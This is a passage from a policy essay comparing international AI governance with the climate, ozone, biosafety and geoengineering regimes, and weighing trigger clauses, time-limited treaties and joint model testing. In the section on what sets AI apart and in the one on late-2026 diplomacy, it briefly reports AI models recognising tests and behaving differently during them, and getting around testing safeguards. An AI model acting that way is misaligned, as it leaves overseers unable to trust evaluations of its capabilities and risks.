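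## Comparison with climate, ozone and biotechnology

Environmental negotiators have less reason than arms negotiators to suspect each other of hiding weapons, so their treaties show more clearly what happens when nobody has the facts. Their record is evidence against the view that agreements fail mainly because of uncertainty. States limited ozone-depleting chemicals before scientists had proved the damage, but they still struggle to limit greenhouse gases long after scientists settled what causes global warming.

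### Climate change

In the 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, Allan, Arias and colleagues call it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Scientists are less sure how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. They usually express this warming as climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles.

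| Assessment | Likely range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Charney Report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | 1.5°C |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity was no narrower in 2013 than in 1979, though scientists had learned more than this suggests. Gyuleva, Knutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical noise and missing forcing limit estimates of Earth's feedback* that the 1979 figures came from just two early climate models. The 2021 range combines modern observations, many models and evidence from ancient climates.

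High values are particularly hard to rule out. In its simplest form, climate sensitivity is

S = F / λ

where *F* is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, and λ is the extra heat that Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. If *F* is 3.9 watts per square metre and λ is 1.3, the sensitivity is 3°C. If λ is really 1.6, the sensitivity is 2.4°C, but if λ is 1.0, it is 3.9°C. The same error in λ therefore makes a larger difference at the top of the range than at the bottom.

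Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, simulated what scientists could learn from future measurements of temperature and ocean heat. If the true climate sensitivity is about 5°C, even measurements up to 2100 would leave a range of estimates 2.9°C wide, largely because the deep ocean responds slowly. The warming that today's governments have to plan for is easier to estimate. If the true sensitivity is 3°C, measurements up to 2050 would narrow the range of expected warming by 2100 from 1.6°C to about 0.5°C. Climate research is slow, but its findings accumulate because the properties of carbon dioxide don't change while scientists study it.

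Tipping points may stay uncertain for longer. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024) concludes that even if a part of the climate system, such as the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, is approaching collapse, past data cannot reliably show when it will collapse. Uncertainty of this kind undermined cooperation in the Magdeburg experiments.

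But the latest climate talks failed for reasons other than scientific uncertainty. COP31, the annual UN conference, ended in Antalya in November 2026 without agreement on its main pact. A small group of countries blocked language on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text without it, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries also complained about slow progress on finance, including a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt. A more precise estimate of climate sensitivity would not have settled who should give up fossil fuels or who should pay.

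The conference works by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most want. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. AI negotiators could similarly agree on every test result and still fail to reach a deal because one country expected to lose more than the others.

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

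Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine. Other researchers had already theorised that chlorine there would destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

States responded in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which promoted research and monitoring but set no limits, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. That May, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986, and dozens of states signed the Montreal Protocol nine months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

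In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), the treaty's chief American negotiator, describes how little anyone could prove about ozone loss when countries signed it. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease, and most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Benedick says the proof came in March 1988, six months after the signing.

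The cause of ozone loss was still unproven when governments negotiated over it, but negotiators had a much clearer idea of what would happen if the theory was right. Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the effects of ozone loss would have been global and fatal within decades, whereas nobody could yet predict the timing, location or severity of climate damage. The size of that damage remains uncertain, although the cause of climate change is clear. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that governments may act more readily when they can picture the disaster than when they only know its cause. Governments disagree about both the causes and the consequences of potential harm from AI.

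Precaution against ozone depletion was also cheap compared with the danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in long-term benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the treaty was worth signing even if the theory of ozone depletion had only a 1% chance of being right. The agency also estimated that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion by acting alone, so it had less reason to worry about other countries cheating. AI negotiators can't make a similar calculation, because the cost of restraint might be as large as the harm it prevents.

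The first limits proved too weak. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without visibly affecting ozone, but beyond that level the ozone layer began to collapse each spring. By the late 1980s the concentration was about 3 parts per billion and still rising, so the world had crossed the threshold before anyone knew it existed. Scientists then found that merely stabilising the concentration would make the hole permanent.

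American and Japanese satellites had passed over the ozone hole, but it went unreported because their software rejected readings far below what the models predicted. AI testers could make a similar mistake if they look only for abilities they expect to find.

### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Manufacturers could replace CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* recounts that DuPont was still telling Congress in 1987 that the science was inconclusive. European governments insisted that alternatives did not exist or would cost too much. Many substitutes appeared only after the treaty had created a market for them. AT&T, for example, worked with a Florida citrus grower on new solvents for circuit boards.

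AI has few substitutes like those that replaced CFCs. A refrigerator needs a coolant, but the coolant does not have to be a CFC. AI's useful and harmful abilities are harder to separate, as Moonshot's attempt to limit its model's hacking skills showed. In some fields, a specialised system might provide much of the benefit with less danger. For example, a model that only reads medical scans cannot attack a power grid. A government would still have to judge what it would lose by giving up the general model.

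The Montreal Protocol also made it costly to stay outside. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries that did not join, and they could extend the ban to products made with CFCs. Each new member reduced the market left to outsiders. The treaty took effect only after states responsible for two thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, which assured early members that they would not be acting alone. These rules made the problem more like a coordination game, in which each country is better off joining if enough others do.

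States could use access to advanced chips in a similar way, since few companies make them. This would put pressure on most countries but much less on the United States, which designs the leading chips, or on China, which is developing its own. A trade ban also works best on goods that customs officers can find, but anyone can copy a released model across a border in minutes.

Poorer countries needed a different incentive. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the negotiations that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a "rich man's solution". The parties later created a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. Such a fund would be harder to design for AI because, while a factory owner can bill it for the cost of new equipment, nobody can calculate compensation for a medicine that AI might have discovered.

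The parties to the ozone negotiations also shared a body of evidence. About 150 scientists from several countries had worked for more than a year on an ozone assessment that ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick considers such agreement on the data a precondition for the treaty. The Montreal Protocol then set up expert panels on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The International AI Safety Report is a start on similar shared evidence for AI, but its contributors depend on companies for access to the most advanced models, whereas ozone researchers could take their own measurements with balloons and aircraft.

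Finally, the parties could correct the treaty. If they fail to reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without further ratification. They can also add chemicals by amendment, which each state must ratify. The list grew from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

AI negotiators could copy this procedure, but it might not protect them as well. Chlorine had built up over decades, and the ozone layer could slowly recover once emissions fell, so the parties had time to discover that their first limit was inadequate and replace it. If a company trained a dangerous AI model under a limit that proved too high, lowering the limit would not remove the model.

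### The Cartagena Protocol

Climate and ozone negotiators knew the benefits they were giving up, because people already used fossil fuels and CFCs. Biotechnology is closer to AI because its benefits and harms are both uncertain. A genetically modified crop might raise harvests in poor countries, but its genes might also spread to wild plants.

States adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in 2000 to deal with trade in living modified organisms. Before an exporter first sends such an organism abroad for release into the environment, for example as seed, the importing government must receive notice and can require a risk assessment. The government can then accept the organism, ask for more information or refuse it, even when scientists are not certain of the harm. Under the protocol, missing knowledge does not in itself show either danger or safety, and the exporter can ask for a review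 when new evidence appears.

States can cooperate under the Cartagena Protocol without agreeing on how dangerous a modified organism is, because each importing country decides for itself whether to accept it. They could use the same approach for some AI products. For example, a health ministry unsure about a foreign diagnostic model could refuse to let hospitals use it. But the protocol does little to restrict what a country develops at home, so a similar AI treaty would not protect a country from a hacker using a model on a server abroad, or from models developed in a rival's military laboratory.

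The right to refuse also moved the disagreement outside the protocol. Rabitz observes that governments with weak agricultural biotechnology industries tend to prefer precaution, while those with strong industries want rules that protect their exports. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all major crop exporters, never became parties to the Cartagena Protocol. Three of them complained to the World Trade Organization about European delays in approving modified crops. In 2006 a panel ruled largely in their favour and held that it did not have to take the protocol into account. A rule that allows caution under uncertainty may therefore attract mainly the states that already favour caution.

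The protocol also created the Biosafety Clearing-House, through which governments share information about modified organisms. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, treats it as an example of how institutions can reduce uncertainty about a technology. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a similar registry for advanced civilian AI research. States may be reluctant to contribute to either if disclosure would hurt their industries and their competitors disclose less.

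### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biologists design new organisms or substantially redesign existing ones. Some hope to spread an engineered gene through a whole wild species, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This might save many lives, or it might irreversibly damage an ecosystem. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so one country's decision could affect its neighbours.

International rules have remained weak. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Cartagena Protocol, governments have adopted non-binding decisions that mostly repeat existing commitments. The World Health Organization has issued voluntary guidelines on modified mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed synthetic biology at their review conferences but, according to Rabitz, have not produced specific rules.

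Rabitz attributes this partly to uncertainty. The commercial value may be vast but is still abstract, and the risks of many applications are extremely hard to predict, so governments struggle to work out what they want. He also blames unequal capacity, because a few industrialised countries and China dominate the research. Countries with little capacity ask for a share of the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that might weaken its companies' patents or burden them with risk assessments.

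This resembles the politics of AI closely, but it does not show how much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty, because both of Rabitz's causes are present and either might have been enough to keep the rules shallow. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that clearer knowledge would not have solved every problem. States knew in 1972 that biological weapons could kill people, but they agreed to a ban with no formal means of verification. Wasil and colleagues conclude that this gap allowed violations. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

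### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists know the basic idea works because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth in a similar way, by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. They know much less about how years of spraying would affect rainfall in particular regions. Spraying could prevent deadly heat in one country while also weakening the monsoon in another.

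Research can answer only some of these questions. A small release of particles can show how they behave, but not how the world's climate would respond. Scientists could learn that with confidence only by spraying so much, for so long, that the experiment would amount to using the technology. AI has a milder version of this problem, since some effects of a model appear only after millions of people have used it.

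In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for restraint on large-scale geoengineering until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, but the decision was not binding. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, states could not agree to commission an assessment of the technology. Another attempt in 2024 also failed. Some governments feared that research would make deployment more acceptable, while others did not want a UN body to influence their choices. Proposing to study a technology before regulating it can therefore be as contentious as proposing limits.

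A geoengineering programme would be difficult to keep secret, because satellites can detect particles in the upper atmosphere. A state could also stop spraying the particles, although stopping suddenly after many years would cause rapid warming. The use of AI models generally can't be detected or stopped so readily, because their owners can copy them and run them out of sight.

The five comparison questions bring out how much these fields differ from one another.

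| | Climate change | Ozone in 1987 | Synthetic biology | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the knowledge? | Everyone | Everyone, though companies knew more about substitutes | Everyone about effects, outsiders about private research | Everyone |
| Are benefits as uncertain as harms? | No, fossil fuels are familiar | No, CFCs were familiar | Yes | Yes |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, in tons of emissions | Yes, in tons of chemicals | They can count organisms but not judge their effects | Yes, by measuring particles |
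| Does research reduce the uncertainty? | Slowly | Yes, within months of signing | Partly, but it also creates new organisms | Partly, short of full use |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Over years | Over years | Over years |

### What remains special to AI

AI has a wider range of uses than CFCs or biotechnology, but the difference is one of degree. Manufacturers put CFCs into thousands of products, and biotechnology already affects medicine, farming and industry. The difference still affects how limits work. The Montreal Protocol limited each country's total production and consumption of CFCs, so manufacturers could switch first where substitutes were easy to find and keep using CFCs longer in other products. A limit on training a general AI model leaves less room for such choices, because the same model may serve a hospital, a bank and an army.

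AI also changes much faster than the other three fields. The IPCC's main reports appear every six or seven years, and the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels report at least every four. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about ten-thousandfold in four years. The trend may not last that long, but even a much slower one would leave a four-year-old assessment badly out of date. Biotechnology develops more slowly because biologists usually have to grow cells or run field trials to find out whether a design works, while AI developers can test many software ideas in a day.

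Makers of other technologies have also failed to understand their own products. Manufacturers tested CFCs by the usual industrial standards and declared them completely safe, because nobody had thought about what they might do thirty miles above the ground. Similarly, a biologist may not know how an engineered organism will behave in the wild. But the harm from CFCs was a side effect that nobody could aim at an enemy, whereas someone who discovers a hidden ability in an AI model can use it deliberately. AI testers also have to start again, at least in part, with each new model, while what chemists learned about CFCs applied to every later batch.

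Uncertainty about AI seems to differ in kind from uncertainty about climate, ozone and biotechnology in one respect, because some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Microbes may grow differently in a laboratory than in soil, but not because they recognise that they are being tested. Negotiators may therefore have to doubt a test result even when both sides trust the inspectors and their equipment.

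Private companies held important knowledge in earlier negotiations too. European chemical executives served on official delegations in the ozone talks, and Benedick's team came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association opposed controls, but it also helped to reduce the uncertainty. When Britain stopped funding its ozone researchers in Antarctica in 1985, the association paid for their work because its members wanted a definite answer so that they could plan.

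AI companies have more control over the evidence than chemical companies did. Chesterman points out that a few of them decide what to build, which safeguards to use and when to release a model. Outsiders can study a released model, but they need the company's permission to examine an unreleased one. Biotechnology companies also protect their research, so this difference is again one of degree.

Biotechnology provides the best case against treating AI as unique. In both fields, the same knowledge can help or harm people, the benefits are as hard to predict as the harms, and a few countries and companies do most of the advanced work. Civilian laboratories can hide military research, and a released organism can multiply beyond its maker's control, as can a downloaded model. The shallow rules on synthetic biology may be a better guide to early AI treaties than the Montreal Protocol.

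AI differs most from these cases in how much governments want the technology. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. A government can give up a weapon it does not much want without knowing exactly what the weapon could do. The leading powers want advanced AI for their armies as well as their economies, and some of their advisers expect it to give a lasting advantage to the country that develops it first. These governments are therefore likely to demand much stronger evidence of danger before they accept a limit.

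## Ways to agree despite the uncertainty

If governments wait for stronger evidence of danger before they limit AI, a limit may be much harder to introduce by the time the evidence arrives. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Rabitz).

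### Waiting for better knowledge

Rabitz applies the dilemma to relations between states. While a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capacity keep states from agreeing on much more than declarations and guidelines, as in synthetic biology. A binding treaty becomes easier to negotiate as both obstacles ease, but by then companies and ministries have organised themselves around the technology and its early guidelines. The eventual treaty tends to make those guidelines law with few changes, so weak guidelines make a weak treaty more likely.

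Nuclear power is his example of a mature technology. Its promoters in the 1950s expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter". Experience showed that nuclear power was expensive, that launching the waste into the Sun was impractical, and that no reactor design could remove every risk of an accident. The technology also spread, with reactors running in 32 countries by 2024.

International rules became stricter over the same period. The IAEA issued non-binding safety standards in 1978. Less than a year after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of accidents and one on helping the affected country. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and made existing technical guidance binding. But the first two conventions dealt only with the aftermath of accidents, not prevention. The 1994 convention has weak rules on reporting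 and review and is vague about when a country must close an unsafe reactor.

This history fits the theory, though it can't prove that lock-in was the cause. Rabitz compares the actual treaties with stronger ones that states might have written, but states might have rejected the stronger ones simply to keep foreign inspectors out of their power stations.

The theory also depends on uncertainty shrinking as a technology matures. A reactor built in 1975 was much the same machine in 1995, so what engineers learned from twenty years of operation still applied to the reactors that regulators had to deal with. People learn about an AI model after its release too, but developers soon replace it, so governments that waited would learn mostly about models that were no longer the most important. If users discovered half of a model's remaining unknown abilities every six months, and a stronger model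 replaced it after four, about 63% of the abilities unknown at release would still be unknown when the successor appeared.

Some knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Testers get better at eliciting models' abilities, and economists will learn how quickly hospitals and factories adopt AI. This should gradually improve estimates of the benefits, but it helps less with predicting which dangerous ability will appear next.

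The gap in capacity may narrow faster than it did with reactors, because anyone can download some of the strongest models. But as more countries and companies catch up, a treaty needs the consent of more parties. States also learn who is winning as they wait. If Kolstad is right that states bargain more easily before they know this, delay could make agreement harder even as the facts become clearer.

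### A shared account of the facts

Governments could study AI capabilities together, as they do climate change through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's 195 member states elect a group of scientists to oversee each report and choose its authors, who review published research. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments then meet to approve the result. The panel does not recommend policies, so a government can accept its findings without agreeing to a treaty.

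If a panel with the IPCC's six-to-seven-year cycle had started work when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would publish its first report in 2028 or 2029. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick conclude that assessments of AI must be much faster, which would probably mean consulting fewer people. They suggest separate panels for separate questions, and a service that warns governments of dangers as they emerge, much as the Financial Stability Board does for the world's banks and markets.

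Klein and Patrick add that AI companies keep much of the evidence to themselves, so a panel would need standing arrangements with them to examine the latest models. Company experts might also have to help write the reports, and governments might then distrust findings they hoped to use to regulate those companies.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley in 2023. A team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because a yearly report was too slow.

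The United Nations has since set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026, warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). A brief in November encouraged countries to test models in their own languages, because in many languages models perform worse and can be less safe. The panel may matter most to countries without their own AI expertise. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

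Some governments also test models together. In 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of national AI institutes, which included the United States but not China. In their first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The second exercise tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and the third, in 2025, examined AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Testers mainly wanted to learn whether teams in different countries would get comparable results. They found that small choices, such as whether a person or another model marks the answers, can affect the score.

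This cooperation probably would not extend to what rivals most want to know. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so taking part revealed no secrets. The British and American testers who examined Kimi K3 were studying a Chinese model, but their governments are close allies. The London think tank Chatham House points out that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about their models' abilities and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. It also believes China could not accept verification that gives outsiders access to a model's parameters and training.

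Joint assessment can therefore help all governments learn what published models do and where experts disagree about the next ones, but not what is in a rival's laboratory. Rivals might still agree on how to test. If the United States and China used the same procedure to test whether a model could help a beginner make a virus, each could test its own models in private. Neither would have to believe the other's results, but each would at least know what the other meant if it said its models couldn't do this.

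### Agreements that states can revise

States can also sign an agreement that does less damage if their forecasts prove wrong, such as one that expires after a set period. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos analysed a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were unsure about its consequences. But her sample contains only agreements that states reached, so it doesn't show how often uncertainty prevented one.

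The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Koremenos examined in an earlier article, shows how a limited duration can help states agree. In the 1960s West Germany and Italy feared that inspections would hold back their nuclear industries, and they could not tell how the treaty would affect their security. They resisted the permanent commitment that the superpowers wanted. The parties settled on 25 years, with the option of a review conference every five years. In 1995, after long experience of inspections, they extended the treaty indefinitely.

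An AI treaty would need a much shorter term, perhaps two years. This would help states that disagree about the value of a limit, because a sceptical state could leave after two years if it turned out to be right. If states learned nothing in that time, a shorter term would not help, because it would reduce the hopeful side's expected gain along with the sceptical side's expected loss. However, both sides might buy chips during the treaty so that they could train larger models as soon as it expired.

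An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. World trade rules, for example, let a government raise tariffs for a time if an unexpected surge of imports seriously harms an industry. An AI treaty could let a state exceed a compute ceiling during a pandemic to train a model for vaccine development. Unlike a tariff increase, the model could not simply be reversed, because it would still exist after the pandemic. The parties would have to decide beforehand who could keep it and how it would be secured.

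Withdrawal clauses raise a similar problem. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. In the earlier illustration, a training run of 10²⁶ operations took 100 days. With the same notice period, a state that started such a run when it gave notice would finish about ten days after leaving an AI agreement.

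Negotiators who can't yet agree on limits can start with a framework treaty, which sets out general aims, regular meetings and scientific reporting, and add binding protocols later. The ozone convention of 1985 led to the first limits within two and a half years, and its parties can now tighten some limits without ratifying the changes. The climate convention of 1992 produced the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified it and global emissions kept rising. A framework gives states a place to negotiate once they want limits, but does little to persuade them that limits are needed.

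Some bargains also work without perfect monitoring. *The IAEA Solution* models one in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the other country can start racing again, so neither has to rely on a single promise of payment. But in this model, when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a country that is just behind would rather try to win, while one that is far behind has no threat to make. An American government could offer medical discoveries in exchange for Chinese restraint, for example, but both governments would still need a reasonable estimate of the gap.

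### Limits that depend on a test

Governments that disagree about what AI will be able to do may still agree on what they would do if it acquired a particular ability. They can write that response into a treaty as a trigger clause. The parties sign now, but the agreed limit takes effect only when a test shows that a model has the ability.

Suppose a limit deprives each of two states of 100 units of benefit while it is in force, and spares each of them 300 units of harm if a certain dangerous ability appears. State C puts the chance of the ability appearing at 10%, and State D puts it at 60%.

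| | Chance that the ability appears | Value of a limit that starts now | Value of a limit that starts only if the ability appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| State C | 10% | −70 | +20 |
| State D | 60% | +80 | +120 |

C would refuse an immediate limit, and D could not comfortably compensate it, since C would need 70 of the 80 that D expects to gain. With the trigger, both sign without any compensation and without settling who is right, because C thinks that the limit will probably never start and D thinks that it probably will.

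The example assumes that the test is perfect. Suppose instead that it detects the ability 80% of the time when a model has it, and raises a false alarm with probability *f* when no model does. Signing is then worth

C: 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 − 0.9 × 100*f* = 16 − 90*f*

D: 0.6 × 0.8 × 200 − 0.4 × 100*f* = 96 − 40*f*

C, the sceptical state, refuses to sign if the chance of a false alarm is above about 18%, while D signs regardless of that chance. C will therefore push for a test that rarely raises an alarm, and such a test will usually miss more real dangers. The two governments would still disagree, but about how to design the test, and they could run trials to inform that decision.

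If a treaty between two governments imposed a limit once testing showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold, a dispute over the test result would be hard to resolve. The developer's government might object that the testers had run the model with an unrealistic amount of compute, or that the model had seen the questions in training. If both governments had to accept the result, the one with the stronger model could block the limit. If either could trigger the limit alone, the one that was behind could use a doubtful result to stop its rival. An independent panel could decide, but it would need access to unreleased models, which governments are reluctant to give.

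The parties would also have to agree on the test that produces the score. When METR revised its tasks, one model's estimated time horizon fell by more than half, though the model had not changed. Letting testers update the tasks would invite arguments about every update, but without updates, every new model would soon pass the test.

Finally, the trigger has to come well before the danger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 300 hours, and the parties need six months to run the test, settle objections and stop further training. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at about 95 hours. C might then complain that it was giving up benefits because of models that everyone agreed were still safe.

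### Wording that outlasts the technology

Negotiators cannot list in advance every kind of system that might become dangerous, and Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that precise rules work badly for new inventions. Among less precise terms, he distinguishes vague ones, whose coverage people can honestly disagree about, from general ones, which cover a broad category. For example, a park rule banning horse-drawn carriages in 1885 would not have applied to the first motor car a year later, but a general ban on vehicles would have.

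Canfil tested the idea with 450 law students and lawyers, whom he recruited through American law schools with a writing contest worth about $25,000. Each wrote an opinion about a new satellite under an invented treaty that allowed every country 1,000 satellites of a restricted type. The treaty defined this type in either specific or general terms, and the new satellite had either a familiar orbit or an unusual one that never exactly repeats.

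Under the specific wording, participants readily applied the limit to the familiar satellite but tended to exempt the unusual one. Under the general wording, they tended to restrict both. Some participants were advising a neutral registry, and others the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to launch it. Whom they advised made no significant difference to their conclusions, although those advising the government wrote more about its credibility. However, most participants were early in their careers, and a real government can look for a lawyer who will give the answer it wants.

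Canfil also compares two treaties on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists substances by their chemical structure. The Soviet Union had secretly worked on a new family of nerve agents, the novichoks, that were not on the list. New entries came into force more than two years after attackers used a novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Britain in March 2018. One Western proposal would have covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, whereas Russia's version of the same two chemical families covered seven. Two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that was still not on the list.

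The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and prohibits poisonous gases in war in general terms. In the 1960s most states took this to include the tear gas that the United States was using in Vietnam, although the protocol does not mention it. The United States renounced most military use of tear gas only in 1975, as the war was ending. Most states may therefore agree that a general prohibition covers a weapon long before a state using that weapon stops.

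The contrast between the treaties is also less sharp than Canfil suggests. Besides its list, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a general rule that treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine. Poisoning someone with a novichok was therefore illegal all along. The list mainly determines what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

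An AI treaty could copy this combination. It could prohibit, in general terms, giving anyone access to an AI system that enables them to kill large numbers of people. The parties could keep a separate list of the compute levels and test scores that determine which models inspectors examine, and revise it every few months. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with far less compute, inspectors would not routinely examine it until the next revision, but giving people access to it would still be illegal.

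General wording settles what a rule covers but not what a particular model can do. Canfil's participants had a report describing the satellite's orbit, but a government worried about a rival's secret model would not. Leading states may also resist general terms. Canfil notes that during Cold War arms talks the United States favoured wording that left out technologies where it expected an advantage. An AI power that had privately found a new training method could likewise favour wording that left the method out, and its partners would not know to ask for its inclusion.

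### The diplomacy of late 2026

Recent diplomacy on AI has focused on testing and reporting. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

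French President Emmanuel Macron followed this with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Britain and Japan. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signers, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

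The signers promised to develop common methods of evaluation, share warnings of serious incidents and publish their test results in a standard format. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, even during training. These steps would help reduce shared ignorance, but the promise to publish covers only "non-sensitive findings". A result showing that a model could disable a power grid would surely be sensitive, so the published results may leave out those that matter most in negotiating a treaty. The declaration also sets no common level of risk at which a developer must stop, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

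The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits it. The difference may only reflect a late edit. But if Rabitz is right, later treaties may copy the wording of early declarations, so that wording deserves attention.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December,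 so someone else will have to pursue the plan. A year is very little time for such negotiations, but if METR's trend continues, the time horizons of the best models will grow about tenfold in that time.

Britain, Japan and France can improve evaluation methods while the United States and China stay out, but a limit on the most advanced models would achieve little without those two countries. In September President Trump met AI executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Macron has suggested making access to markets conditional on accepting the Paris principles. This might bring in Google and Meta even if the US government stays out, but it probably would not bring in a military laboratory.

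Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, proposed requiring the power to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency as a condition of buying them. A small country could do this without a treaty. It would not have to predict what a model could do, because it could act once something went wrong. But this power would not protect a Barbadian bank from a criminal who attacked it with a model running in another country.

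### Preparing for a crisis instead

Some analysts think efforts to prevent harm through international agreements are largely misplaced. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive agreements are nearly impossible and that researchers should prepare for narrow deals after something goes wrong. Chatham House likewise thinks durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis.

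Part of Leicht's argument is about interests. The United States can regulate its own companies at home and needs little from other countries on AI, while both great powers guard the secrets that inspectors would want to see. Another part is about uncertainty. Governments keep changing their minds about what AI is and how much it matters, and will do so several times during any long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a market. As AI became more prominent, political leaders took over from officials and reopened old compromises, and the act almost failed. Even a treaty that serves every government's interests today might no longer serve any of them by the time it is ready to sign.

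Revision clauses only partly solve this problem. They let parties change a limit as their estimates change, but they do not help if a government that treated AI as a consumer safety issue decides halfway through the talks that it is a matter of military survival.

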